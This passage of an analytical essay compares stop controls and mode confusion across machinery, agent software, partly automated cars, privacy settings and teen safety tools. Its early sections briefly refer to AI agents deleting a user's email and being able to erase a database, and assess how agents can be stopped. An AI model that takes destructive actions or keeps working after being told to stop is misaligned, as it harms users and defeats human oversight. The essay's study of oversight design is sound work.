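Engineers have long had to design stops for machines that can injure someone quickly. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), requires that a person be able to trigger the stop with a single action. The stop must be available and operational at all times, and must override the machine's other functions without impairing other protective measures, such as those for releasing a trapped person. Manufacturers that follow the European edition (ISO, 2015) are presumed to comply with the EU's Machinery Directive.

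According to Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, an emergency stop command must have priority over all others, and the safety controller must process it in every cycle. OpenClaw's stop words come fairly close to this because they bypass the queue of ordinary messages. But unlike a stop button, they require a frightened person to remember the right phrase.

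IDEC, which makes such switches, explains that a machine must also stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the switch. OpenClaw's "interrupt" setting ends the current run when any new message arrives, but the agent then starts working on that message. This is an improvement, because the model receives a message like "please stop deleting my email" promptly and with no run in progress, but nothing keeps the agent stopped.

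Cutting a machine's power immediately isn't always the best way to stop it. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises an older edition of the standard, lists two types of stop. Category 0 removes the power at once, while category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled halt and then removes it. Killing an agent's process resembles category 0 and could leave a file half written or a payment made but not recorded. An agent version of category 1 might give the model a few seconds to finish or reverse its current step and then end the process regardless. The time limit is needed because the stop would otherwise depend on the model again.

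The comparison also shows that engineers expect little of an emergency stop. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, ranks it below safer design and technical protection because a person has to trigger it. The standard doesn't apply to machines on which a stop wouldn't reduce the risk. An agent that can erase a database with one command is similar to those machines. Replit's separation of the databases was the kind of safer design that should come first.

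### Stop options in deployed agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four of the other ten ran autonomously with no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents.

On some business platforms, the only choices were to stop every agent or to withdraw the deployed agent altogether. Stopping every agent is a real option, but a company with one faulty agent may hesitate to shut down twenty good ones. That hesitation adds to the time to decide in the formula above.

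Staufer and colleagues also found that users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, couldn't easily intervene once a task had begun. These agents work on live websites, where they can submit forms or place orders that may be hard to reverse.

The index covers the agents' documentation, and Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents themselves. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. An agent may therefore have an undocumented stop command, or a documented one that doesn't work in time. OpenClaw wasn't in the index, but its documentation described "/stop" and the six stop words before Yue's agent started on her inbox.

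## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

The driver of a partly automated car can intervene with the brake, steering wheel or accelerator, which are within reach, whereas OpenClaw's users have to remember the right phrase. But the effects of these controls depend on which mode the car is in, and drivers can be wrong about that. Mode confusion is a user's false belief about which mode a system is in, and so about what it will do and what the user must do. It can make a working control useless or dangerous.

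### The same digits for two descents

Researchers studied a mild form of the problem in text editors in the 1980s. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) mentions that one key in these editors could have several functions depending on the mode. Mistaking the mode in an airliner can kill people.

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. A320 pilots could set the descent with a single knob that had two modes. In one mode the number set an angle, and in the other it set a rate in hundreds of feet per minute. A descent of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and one of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

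At 150 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 880 feet per minute. In the wrong mode, the same digits set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, almost four times as fast. Investigators couldn't establish exactly what the crew had done, but thought the pilots had probably meant to set the angle and had set the rate instead. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate with four digits.

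On this account, the knob worked, but its setting could mean two things, and only a decimal point and a small label showed which one applied. A pilot who glanced at the display to check the setting would have seen the expected digits.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots' use of cockpit automation, argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that such errors were becoming more likely, partly because each extra mode gives people more to learn and keep track of. Cockpit automation could also change modes without a new command, for example when the aircraft reached a chosen altitude, so pilots couldn't work out the current mode just by remembering what they had last done. In Sarter and Woods's simulator studies, pilots generally managed routine flights well, but unusual situations with little time to think revealed gaps in their understanding.

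### Two kinds of automation in one car

The engineering organisation SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the important boundary for drivers is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly and remains fully responsible. The driver's controls are a veto switch, because the car carries on unless the driver steps in. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, such as light traffic on certain roads. Drivers can do something else but must take over when the car alerts them.

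Some cars offer both levels. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still require them to watch the road, so having their hands free no longer means they can stop paying attention.

*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) and *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) draw on the same drives, in which 16 people drove a Volvo with Level 2 and Level 3 modes on a public highway in Gothenburg. The Level 2 system was real, but a person in the back seat simulated the Level 3 system using concealed controls. A second hidden operator ran the dashboard messages.

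The participants were aged 23 to 70, drove to work every day and had adaptive cruise control in their own cars. The researchers explained both systems beforehand. Each person then drove for about 45 minutes, thinking aloud, with Level 3 available for about eight minutes in each direction. Halfway through, the researchers switched between two versions of the dashboard display, in an order that varied between participants. One version showed only the most relevant information, and an earlier study had found that it could confuse people. The other gave more explicit cues about what the system could do and what the driver had to do.

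Novakazi and colleagues counted 64 errors:

| Type of error | Drivers who made it | Errors with simpler display | Errors with clearer display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to do something required | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Did something wrong or unnecessary | 5 | 19 | 18 |
| Confused the modes | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| All types | – | 31 | 33 |

The clearer display didn't reduce the total number of errors. Novakazi and colleagues compared the errors with what drivers said during the drive and in interviews, and concluded that most came from beliefs the drivers already held. Several drivers tried to start Level 3 where it wasn't available. One had read about such systems and said, "I think it works good even in the city", although the researchers had explained that this one worked only on certain highways. Others assumed the car would behave like their own.

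Five drivers wrongly took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, while three needlessly kept them on it in Level 3. One driver felt "responsible 100% of the time", even in Level 3. The errors during transfers of control are more worrying. When asked to take over, two drivers adjusted their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the two required buttons. Three others were unsure of the mode after leaving Level 3, and two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, when it had returned to manual driving. A driver with that belief could wait for the car to brake when it would not brake by itself.

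### How much the display matters

Novakazi and colleagues conclude that a better display can't solve the problem by itself. This seems right, but the other paper gives some reason to think that displays matter more than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues classified the errors differently, and found that drivers tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable 16 times with the simpler display and only three times with the clearer one. They doubt that the display caused the difference, because both versions gave much the same information about availability and the interviews didn't favour either. A few persistent people could also have produced it. (The paper is unclear about how many drivers made these attempts, giving four in the text and 15 in a table.)

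The studies didn't test whether changing participants' preconceptions would change their errors. The researchers assigned each error to a single main cause, though they acknowledge that the causes overlap. Five people made all 37 of the wrong or unnecessary actions, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such errors are among drivers in general. Volvo Cars supported the research. The best-supported finding is that drivers can hear an explanation, see a display designed to prevent confusion and still misunderstand what the car expects of them.

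More practice may not be enough. Novakazi and colleagues cite an earlier seven-month study of people with new cars, in which drivers' ideas about the systems still shaped how they used them. Adding sounds may not be enough either. Kim and colleagues describe another road study in which drivers switched the automation off by accident and didn't notice, despite a visual and an audible signal. They often realised only when the car didn't slow down as they expected.

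### Confused, or just sending a text?

Plum and Shi, of Germany's federal highway research institute, criticise how researchers infer mode confusion from behaviour, because the same behaviour can have different causes. In their example, a driver texts a spouse while using a Level 2 system. The driver may believe that the car is in Level 3, which would be mode confusion, or may know that the car needs supervision and decide that the message matters more.

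A confused driver may also do the right thing by chance, or because the car's design encourages it. Plum and Shi therefore recommend combining several measures, such as eye movements, reactions to faults and questions about what the driver believes.

Which remedy will work depends on whether drivers have mistaken the car's mode or are knowingly taking a risk. Suppose 30 out of 100 drivers let go of the wheel in a car that requires their hands on it, ten because they have mistaken the mode and 20 knowingly. A perfect mode display would help at most ten of them, because the other 20 already know the mode. Those 20 might need an alarm, a less tempting system or a stronger reason to pay attention.

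The Gothenburg studies partly meet this criticism because the researchers also listened to what drivers said. But Kim and colleagues deliberately use "mode confusion" broadly, to include uncertainty about the driver's role as well as false beliefs about the current mode. In two of their 11 hands-off cases, drivers kept their hands hovering near the wheel, apparently to test the system. A driver who keeps hold of the wheel in Level 3 may be acting from habit. If "mode confusion" meant only false beliefs about the current mode, some of these drivers would not count as confused.

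### Owners who misread their own cars

People who use such systems regularly can misunderstand them too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, surveyed about 600 owners who routinely used one of three Level 2 systems, none of which could replace a driver. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

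These figures are several years old, and the systems have since changed. They also don't isolate the effect of the design, because the owners differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, for example, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Super Cruise also allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its advertisements showed people clapping along to a song. Still, the gap between 12% and 53% is large enough to suggest that design and marketing played some part, as the IIHS thinks.

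The systems also differed, less visibly, in how they responded when a driver steered by hand. Nissan's stayed on, Tesla's stopped keeping the car in its lane, and Cadillac's paused until the driver had finished steering. A Tesla driver who moved over slightly to give a lorry more room could therefore switch off the steering assistance by accident.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, asked 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan cars whether their car's system kept steering when the driver also steered. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems did, while those from Tesla and General Motors did not. Most owners in all four groups thought that theirs did. Many Tesla and General Motors owners therefore didn't know that using the steering wheel would stop the system from steering.

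The owners also watched videos of driving situations and said what they would do. In every situation, owners of cars that kept steering with them were more willing to move to one side of the lane. They were also more likely to want their hands on the wheel when a large vehicle was in the next lane. These were stated intentions, and people who buy a Ford or Nissan may differ from people who buy a Tesla. But the result makes sense, because drivers have more reason to make small corrections if the system keeps helping when they do. Making those corrections may also keep them more alert.

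### Watching the driver

Level 2 systems depend on a driver's supervision, so carmakers have added ways to check for it. All three systems in the 2022 survey used sensors in the steering wheel to detect the driver's hands. Super Cruise also had a camera that monitored whether the driver was looking at the road, and Autopilot had one from 2021. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, Super Cruise and Autopilot could switch off and prevent the driver from restarting them for a while.

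About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said that their system had at some point switched off and wouldn't come back on. Some had mistaken a temporary pause for a lockout, which is a kind of mode confusion. But the IIHS thinks the figure also shows that many drivers had ignored warnings or repeatedly broken the rules for using the system. By contrast, many ProPILOT Assist users had never received even a reminder to pay attention.

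Drivers didn't seem to mind this supervision much. Most who had received reminders found them helpful. A slim majority of those who had been locked out found it irritating, but most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer once they understood the purpose.

Driver monitoring and mode displays address different problems. Monitoring can detect a driver who knowingly sends a text, whom a better display wouldn't help. But a driver can look straight ahead with both hands on the wheel and still wrongly expect the car to brake for a junction. A camera can detect where the driver is looking much more easily than it can detect that mistake.

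### What the accelerator overrides

Partial automation can complicate a familiar control such as the accelerator. In the Volvo used in Gothenburg, pressing it made the car go faster, as in an ordinary car, but pressing it for long enough also switched Level 2 off. Three drivers accidentally switched the system off with the brake or the accelerator, six times in all. One of them guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

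In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator while driver assistance is on overrides the car's control of its speed. Two fatal crashes have led to disputes about what should happen after a driver does this.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. The cruise control was set to 45 mph, but he had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 mph, according to CleanTechnica (2025). He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and flashing red lights at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

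Braking distance increases roughly with the square of speed, so a car needs about 1.9 times the distance to brake from 62 mph as from 45 mph (62² ÷ 45² ≈ 1.9). The override therefore made the car harder to stop, regardless of any effect it had on the automatic braking.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot should have warned the driver, McGee, and braked (Fortune, 2025). McGee said the car gave no warning. Tesla blamed only the distracted driver and said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology". It also argued that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator (CarComplaints, *Benavides v. Tesla*).

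Tesla's argument explains how the car works better than it explains what the driver understands. A driver who presses the pedal has clearly taken control of the speed, but may not realise that this also affects whether the car will brake for an obstacle. Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial partly because McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). Bloom also noted that drivers might struggle to find the system's risks in the owner's manual on the car's touchscreen. But McGee admitted that he wasn't driving safely, and a driver searching the floor for a phone can't supervise a car, however well they understand it.

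In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla's challenge then moved to a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (凤凰网科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). They argued that excessive damages would discourage useful innovation. That argument would largely leave open what drivers understand about the pedal.

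### A pedal pressed to the floor in Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph.

The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, partly agrees in its preliminary findings (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026). It found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, but the car's data showed that the driver had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, had already said in June that the driver overrode the system. In a post quoted by The Philadelphia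 Inquirer (2026), he said that the car was travelling at 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the pedal after the crash.

Shepardson (2026) observes in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* that the findings support Tesla's claim that the driver's action caused the crash. But the NTSB says it is still investigating every aspect of the crash and hasn't yet determined the probable cause. The preliminary report also doesn't describe how the car steered after the override or what warnings it gave.

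The driver's role is also unclear. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, but that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Prosecutors would presumably view a deliberate press of the pedal very differently from one by an unconscious person. Police arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026) reports that Avila's family has sued both him and Tesla.

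If the data are right, the override worked in the sense that the car followed the pedal, but it is less clear that the car should have. A car could limit its acceleration when it detects a full press on a slow street that is about to end. This might prevent some crashes in which people faint or mistake the accelerator for the brake. But drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard to escape danger, and a car that wrongly limited acceleration would take away the control that is supposed to make Level 2 acceptable. A reasonable compromise might be a limit that applies only in extreme cases and that the driver can cancel with a second deliberate action, though this would add another mode for drivers to understand.

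### A name as a promise

Drivers learn what a control does partly from what the company calls it. The lawyers in the Benavides case argued that the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Fortune (2025). In 2016, the company posted a video captioned "The car is driving itself". A senior Tesla engineer later conceded that it was staged and didn't represent what the car could do, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

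Tesla says that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving both require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, and that neither makes the car autonomous. The word "Supervised" in the current name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", implies something similar, but readers have to use it to correct the impression given by the rest of the name.

On 6 October 2026, Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system doesn't take over the whole task of driving, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla had offered during talks in September to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving", the name it now uses in Europe. Germany in turn supports approving the system across the EU, with a 10% cap on how far it may exceed the speed limit.

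Lambert reports that the rest of the new German web page is largely a translation of the American one. It still says that the car will drive its owner "almost anywhere" under active supervision, and it ends with a section titled "The future is autonomous". Tesla still sold the system in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

Tesla is also fighting a class action by American buyers who say it made false promises about self-driving. It has asked an appeals court to break up the class, arguing that there's no proof every member saw the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. This is a fair point about who was misled by one web page, but drivers in Gothenburg got expectations from magazines and news reports about other companies' cars, so a claim can influence people who never read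 it.

The new name should make some difference, since Novakazi and colleagues cite research in which branding and training materials changed what drivers expected from a system. But the 2022 survey gives reason not to rely on names alone. Super Cruise owners were the most likely to treat their car as self-driving, even though the name suggests self-driving no more than Autopilot does. The hands-free design may have influenced them more than the name did. Existing Tesla owners have also had years to form their ideas about the system under its old name.

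### When a driver can take over

Carmakers and regulators rely heavily on the idea that the driver can always take over. The hardware usually allows this, but to prevent a crash, the driver must also notice the problem, know that it's theirs to solve, choose the right action and have enough time for it to work.

The probabilities of meeting these conditions multiply. As an invented example, if a driver is watching the road in 90% of dangerous moments, correctly understands what the car will and won't do in 95% of those, and acts in time in 90% of the moments when both are true, the driver takes over successfully in 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 77% of dangerous moments, even if the brakes never fail. The remaining 23% are failures of attention, understanding or reaction time, which better brakes would do little to prevent.

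At Level 2, the driver often has to notice the problem without being warned. Many owners in the IIHS survey said they had suddenly had to take over because the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they weren't supposed to. A survey of owners can't include drivers who were killed, so it will tend to make takeovers look more reliable than they are.

At Level 3, the car issues a takeover request, which should help the driver notice the need to act. But a driver who has been reading needs time to look up and understand the traffic, so the request must come early enough. The driver must also give the response the car requires. The two people in Gothenburg who adjusted their hands had noticed the request and were trying to comply, but they hadn't taken control.

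Some of these problems have fairly simple fixes. A car can treat any clear attempt to steer or brake as a takeover. In Gothenburg, the researchers had told participants to use only the buttons in Level 3, for safety, so that result may have little bearing on cars that already accept steering or braking. Kim and colleagues recommend that control always pass back in the same way, whatever mode the car was in before. Keeping steering assistance on when the driver steers prevents one kind of accidental mode change.

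None of these measures would have made McGee look up from the floor. Driver monitoring can help most in cases like this, but it has to warn the driver early enough to respond. If a warning comes too late for even an attentive person to avoid the crash, the driver is still legally in charge of the car but no longer has real control over it.

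## Settings that cover less than their labels suggest

A privacy setting can do less than its users realise. Between July 2016 and September 2024, about 98 million people had a Google setting switched off, which appeared to stop the company from collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps. The setting worked as Google had designed it, but the company still received the data. In September 2025, a jury awarded these people more than $425 million.

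A control's scope is what it governs, such as particular types of data, situations, features or devices. A control can work every time within its scope and still mislead people who think it covers more.

### What Google's switch changed

Google's Web & App Activity setting had a sub-setting for "activity from sites, apps, and devices that use Google services", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). On the same page, Google told users that they could choose "which settings will save data in your Google Account".

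Many apps from other companies contain Firebase, a Google toolkit for app developers. The plaintiffs' expert put its analytics tool in 60% of the top apps. With this tool, data took the following route:

1. The app sent Google a record of the user's interactions with ads, along with identifiers such as the device's advertising ID. It did this whether the setting was on or off.
2. Google's software checked the setting.
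3. If the setting was off, Google logged the data under an identifier for the device and left out the ID of the user's Google account.

The switch therefore controlled whether Google linked the data to an account. Even with the switch off, Google could connect a tap on an ad with a later purchase on the same device. Google said it kept this data separate from people's accounts by encrypting identifiers and forbidding employees to combine the two. The plaintiffs' expert argued that the separation meant little, because Google checked the setting only after collecting and saving a lot of sensitive information.

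The effect of the switch, ΔP, depends on what people expected it to do. If they wanted to stop Google from saving this activity in their account, ΔP was close to one, assuming Google's description is accurate. If they wanted to stop Google from collecting the activity at all, ΔP was zero for apps with the analytics tool, because those apps sent the data whether the switch was on or off.

Google argued that users had agreed to the first promise and that the company had kept it. Its privacy policy distinguished personal information from data that no longer identified anyone, and Google said it used the second kind for harmless record-keeping, not to personalise ads. But the policy's definitions didn't mention the setting. In January 2025, Judge Richard Seeborg found the wording ambiguous and sent the case to trial. One internal Google document listed clicking on an ad or buying something on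 the advertiser's site among the activities the setting saved. Courthouse News reports that Google employees raised concerns between 2017 and 2020 that the setting confused people.

To read the page as Google intended, a user had to notice the words "in your Google Account", guess that Google might also save data somewhere else, and conclude that the switch didn't apply there. Few people adjusting a phone setting would do all that.

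### The verdict and a smaller promise

After a three-week trial, the jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and for intrusion upon seclusion, a similar claim under common law. It rejected the argument that users had consented. It cleared Google of breaking a California law against unauthorised access to computers and data, and awarded no punitive damages.

The $425,651,947 award comes to about $4 a person, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*. The plaintiffs had asked for $31 billion, according to The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026). The jury's foreperson, Michael Bowman, told the lawyers that Google's "consent language should be a little more obvious". Google responded that the verdict reflected a misunderstanding of how its products work, according to Bloomberg Government's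 *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*.

The plaintiffs then asked Seeborg to stop Google from collecting the data and to make it hand over $2.36 billion in profits. He refused both requests in *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). He reasoned that collecting the data was not illegal in itself and that the wrong lay in what Google had told people about it. Google had since added a statement at the top of the settings page that it can collect and use data not associated with a user's account "regardless of these settings". Google may or may not collect the data, Seeborg wrote, "but either way, the user has no say", and he thought the new statement cured the main problem.

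Google fixed the mismatch by promising less, and the switch still can't stop the collection. People who read the new sentence are better off, since they can at least decide whether to use an app that sends data to Google. But the plaintiffs objected that Google had added nothing specific to the switch itself. Seeborg replied that no reasonable user would misunderstand the new text. That may be true of users who read it, but Bowman had said after the verdict that the average user is "probably not a reader".

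On 28 August 2026, Seeborg refused to overturn the verdict and denied the plaintiffs a new trial, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported that Google filed a notice of appeal in September but had not yet set out its arguments. According to the Rodriguez v. Google class action website, nobody will be paid until the courts have dealt with an appeal.

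### When a misleading control breaks the law

Both of the plaintiffs' successful claims in *Rodriguez v. Google* required jurors to find that users reasonably expected privacy and that Google's conduct was highly offensive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026). That is a stricter standard than consumer law usually requires.

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 deception policy, which could also apply to fake feed sliders, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a label has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company can be liable for the false one. Accurate small print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline. Similarly, under EU law, even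 a factually correct statement is misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made.

A placebo slider labelled "Popularity" would be a fairly easy case under these rules, because the label is false on any reading. A switch that works but covers less than people think is a harder case, because the company can argue that the label is true on one reading. Whether that defence succeeds depends on how ordinary users would read the label. A company can avoid the problem by stating the limits next to the switch.

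Facebook is the best-known precedent. Its users could restrict what they shared to friends only. This limited which people could see a post on Facebook, but apps that their friends used could still obtain the information, and most users had no reason to suspect it. Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission over this and other practices, under an order that took effect in 2012 and barred it from misrepresenting its privacy controls. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order, partly by continuing to share data with friends' apps.

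### Sharing more because it feels safer

A privacy control with a narrow scope can leave people worse off than no control if it encourages them to reveal more. *Misplaced Confidences* (Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein, 2013) reports three experiments on this. In one, students filled in a profile for a new campus website. The researchers told some students that they would publish every profile, and others that they would publish a random half. The second group faced less risk of exposure but was less willing to answer sensitive questions, apparently because leaving the decision to chance had removed their control over publication.

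In another experiment, people who could explicitly give or withhold permission to publish their answers revealed more sensitive information than people who had no such choice, and they mostly gave permission. Brandimarte and her colleagues think people focus on whether they control the release of information and neglect what others can do with it afterwards. They call this a control paradox, because a feature meant to protect people can lead them to take more risk.

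Suppose someone posts ten private details, each with a 2% chance of reaching the wrong person. The expected number of leaks is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. A setting that halves the risk reduces this to 0.1, and the person would have to post more than 20 details to exceed the original 0.2. If the setting only appears to halve the risk, every extra detail raises the expected number of leaks above 0.2, and posting 20 doubles it to 0.4.

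These were surveys of students with little at stake, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. In a field study by the economist Catherine Tucker, published in 2014, a social network gave users more control over their personal information partway through an advertising experiment but didn't change how advertisers used it. Users then became nearly twice as likely to click on ads that mentioned details from their profiles. The study measured clicks rather than disclosure, so it wasn't a replication, but people again seem to have relaxed about a use of their data that the new controls didn't cover.

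If a real privacy control makes sharing safer, people may reasonably share more and accept some of the original risk, so none of this is a good argument against such controls. The harm comes when people share more because of protection they don't have. This may have happened to Google's users if they used some apps more freely after turning the setting off, though we can't tell from the experiments how many did.

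### Instagram's safety tools for teenagers

Safety tools also have a scope, but it is usually a set of situations rather than types of data. A tool that blocks messages from strangers, for example, has to recognise who is a stranger and which messages count. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports whether Instagram's tools worked in the situations Meta advertised them for, based on tests by Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University.

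The researchers started with 53 entries on Meta's list of safety features for teenagers and parents. They left out two for methodological reasons and four that weren't mainly about safety. For each of the other 47, they wrote down when the feature should act and what it should do. They then created that situation with test accounts for teenagers, parents and people trying to contact teenagers, and recorded the screen. They kept Instagram's default settings on the teenagers' accounts and tested those accounts when they were new and again two weeks later.

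| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: no longer available, or ineffective | 30 | 64% |
| Yellow: worked, with notable limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Green: worked as advertised | 8 | 17% |

Nine of the red tools never appeared and seemed to have been discontinued. The researchers found that another 20 were trivially easy to get around, by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. (This leaves one of the 30 unexplained.)

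Meta had said that adults couldn't message teenagers who didn't follow them, but in March 2025 an adult test account could. Meta seems to have fixed the problem later. A filter that should have hidden offensive comments left an abusive one visible and gave no warning. Of the 24 tools meant to prevent unwanted contact and bullying, 13 were rated red, six yellow and five green.

The ratings measure more than whether a tool did what Meta promised. A tool could get a yellow rating because users had to switch it on, or because it reduced harm without preventing it. A tool that Meta had advertised as an optional way to reduce harm could therefore work as promised and still not be rated green. The 30 red ratings are stronger evidence of broken promises, though a time reminder that a teenager can dismiss is a different kind of failure from a messaging block that lets an adult through.

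Several of the organisations behind the report are campaigning for stricter laws on social media, and some of their founders are parents who lost children. That is a reason to check their work carefully, which the screen recordings should make easier. Cybersecurity for Democracy took no part in the section on legislation. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to The Independent.

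### A wider test in 2026

In June 2026, the Cybersafety Research Center, run by the same two universities, published a test of 86 features on four platforms. The researchers checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, as they explain in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Only 35 features met both criteria.

According to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*, of the 51 child safety features that failed, nine were missing, 34 were broken and eight worked but were too hard to find or set up. Twelve of the broken features were also hard to find.

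| Platform | Features tested | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 50% |

The percentages come from Duffy, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, and match the total of 51. (Northeastern's chart has slightly different counts for Instagram and YouTube, and its failures add up to only 50.)

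Instagram's failure rate looks almost the same as the 64% from 2025, but the figures don't show whether its tools got better or worse, because the new test left out parental controls, covered fewer Instagram features and counted a well-hidden tool as a failure.

Meta called the new report "fundamentally flawed". Part of its defence was that some tools hadn't appeared because nothing had triggered them. For example, the researchers never saw a warning screen over sensitive content, and Meta said the researchers' feeds may not have contained any sensitive content. This is a fair objection, because the absence of a warning screen isn't a failure if there was nothing to cover.

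Instagram advertises a prompt that asks people to rethink a hurtful comment. The prompt didn't appear when one teenage test account bullied another, and Instagram said it isn't designed to appear when two users follow each other. It may have worked as designed, but teenagers often follow the classmates they bully, so this exception could exclude many of the cases parents care about most.

The two sides also disagree about messages from adults. By 2026, Instagram was blocking adults from starting a conversation with a teenager who didn't follow them, but the restriction no longer applied once the teenager had written first. The researchers thought this compromised the protection. Meta said the feature was working as intended, because a teenager who writes to an adult wants to connect. The company's 2021 announcement accurately referred to starting conversations, but a parent who took it to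 mean that strangers couldn't message their child would be wrong.

Meta also says that teenagers with these protections see less sensitive content, have less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. This could be true even if most of the individual tools fail, because a few strong defaults might account for most of the benefit. Both sets of researchers praised or recommended safe defaults, and the 2026 test rated Instagram's automatic private accounts for teenagers a success. But tests with a handful of accounts can't measure how often real teenagers come to harm, as the 2025 report acknowledges. To show that the tools work, Meta would need to publish a comparison of similar teenagers with and without them.

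### A switch that few people use

Mozilla added a section called AI Controls to its Firefox browser in 2026, after users objected to its plans for AI. One switch, "Block AI enhancements", turns off all the features it covers, and people can also turn them off one by one. Mozilla's chief executive reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (Enzor-DeMeo, 2026) that about 1% of users turned everything off in the following months, and 3% turned off particular features.

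Low use doesn't make the switch cosmetic. If it works as described, ten people in every 1,000 wanted a browser without these features and got one. For them, ΔP is close to one. The average effect across all 1,000 users is only about one percentage point, but the other 990 didn't ask for a change and lost nothing by leaving the switch alone. By contrast, tens of millions of people had Google's setting off, and it had none of the effect on data collection that many of them expected.

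The 1% figure is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that most people like the features, don't mind them or don't know the switch exists. The last possibility is worth checking, since many YouTube users had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI, and argues that being able to turn the features off matters most. That may be true, but Mozilla's figures measure how many people used the switch, so they can't show how much everyone else values having it.

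### What counts as AI?

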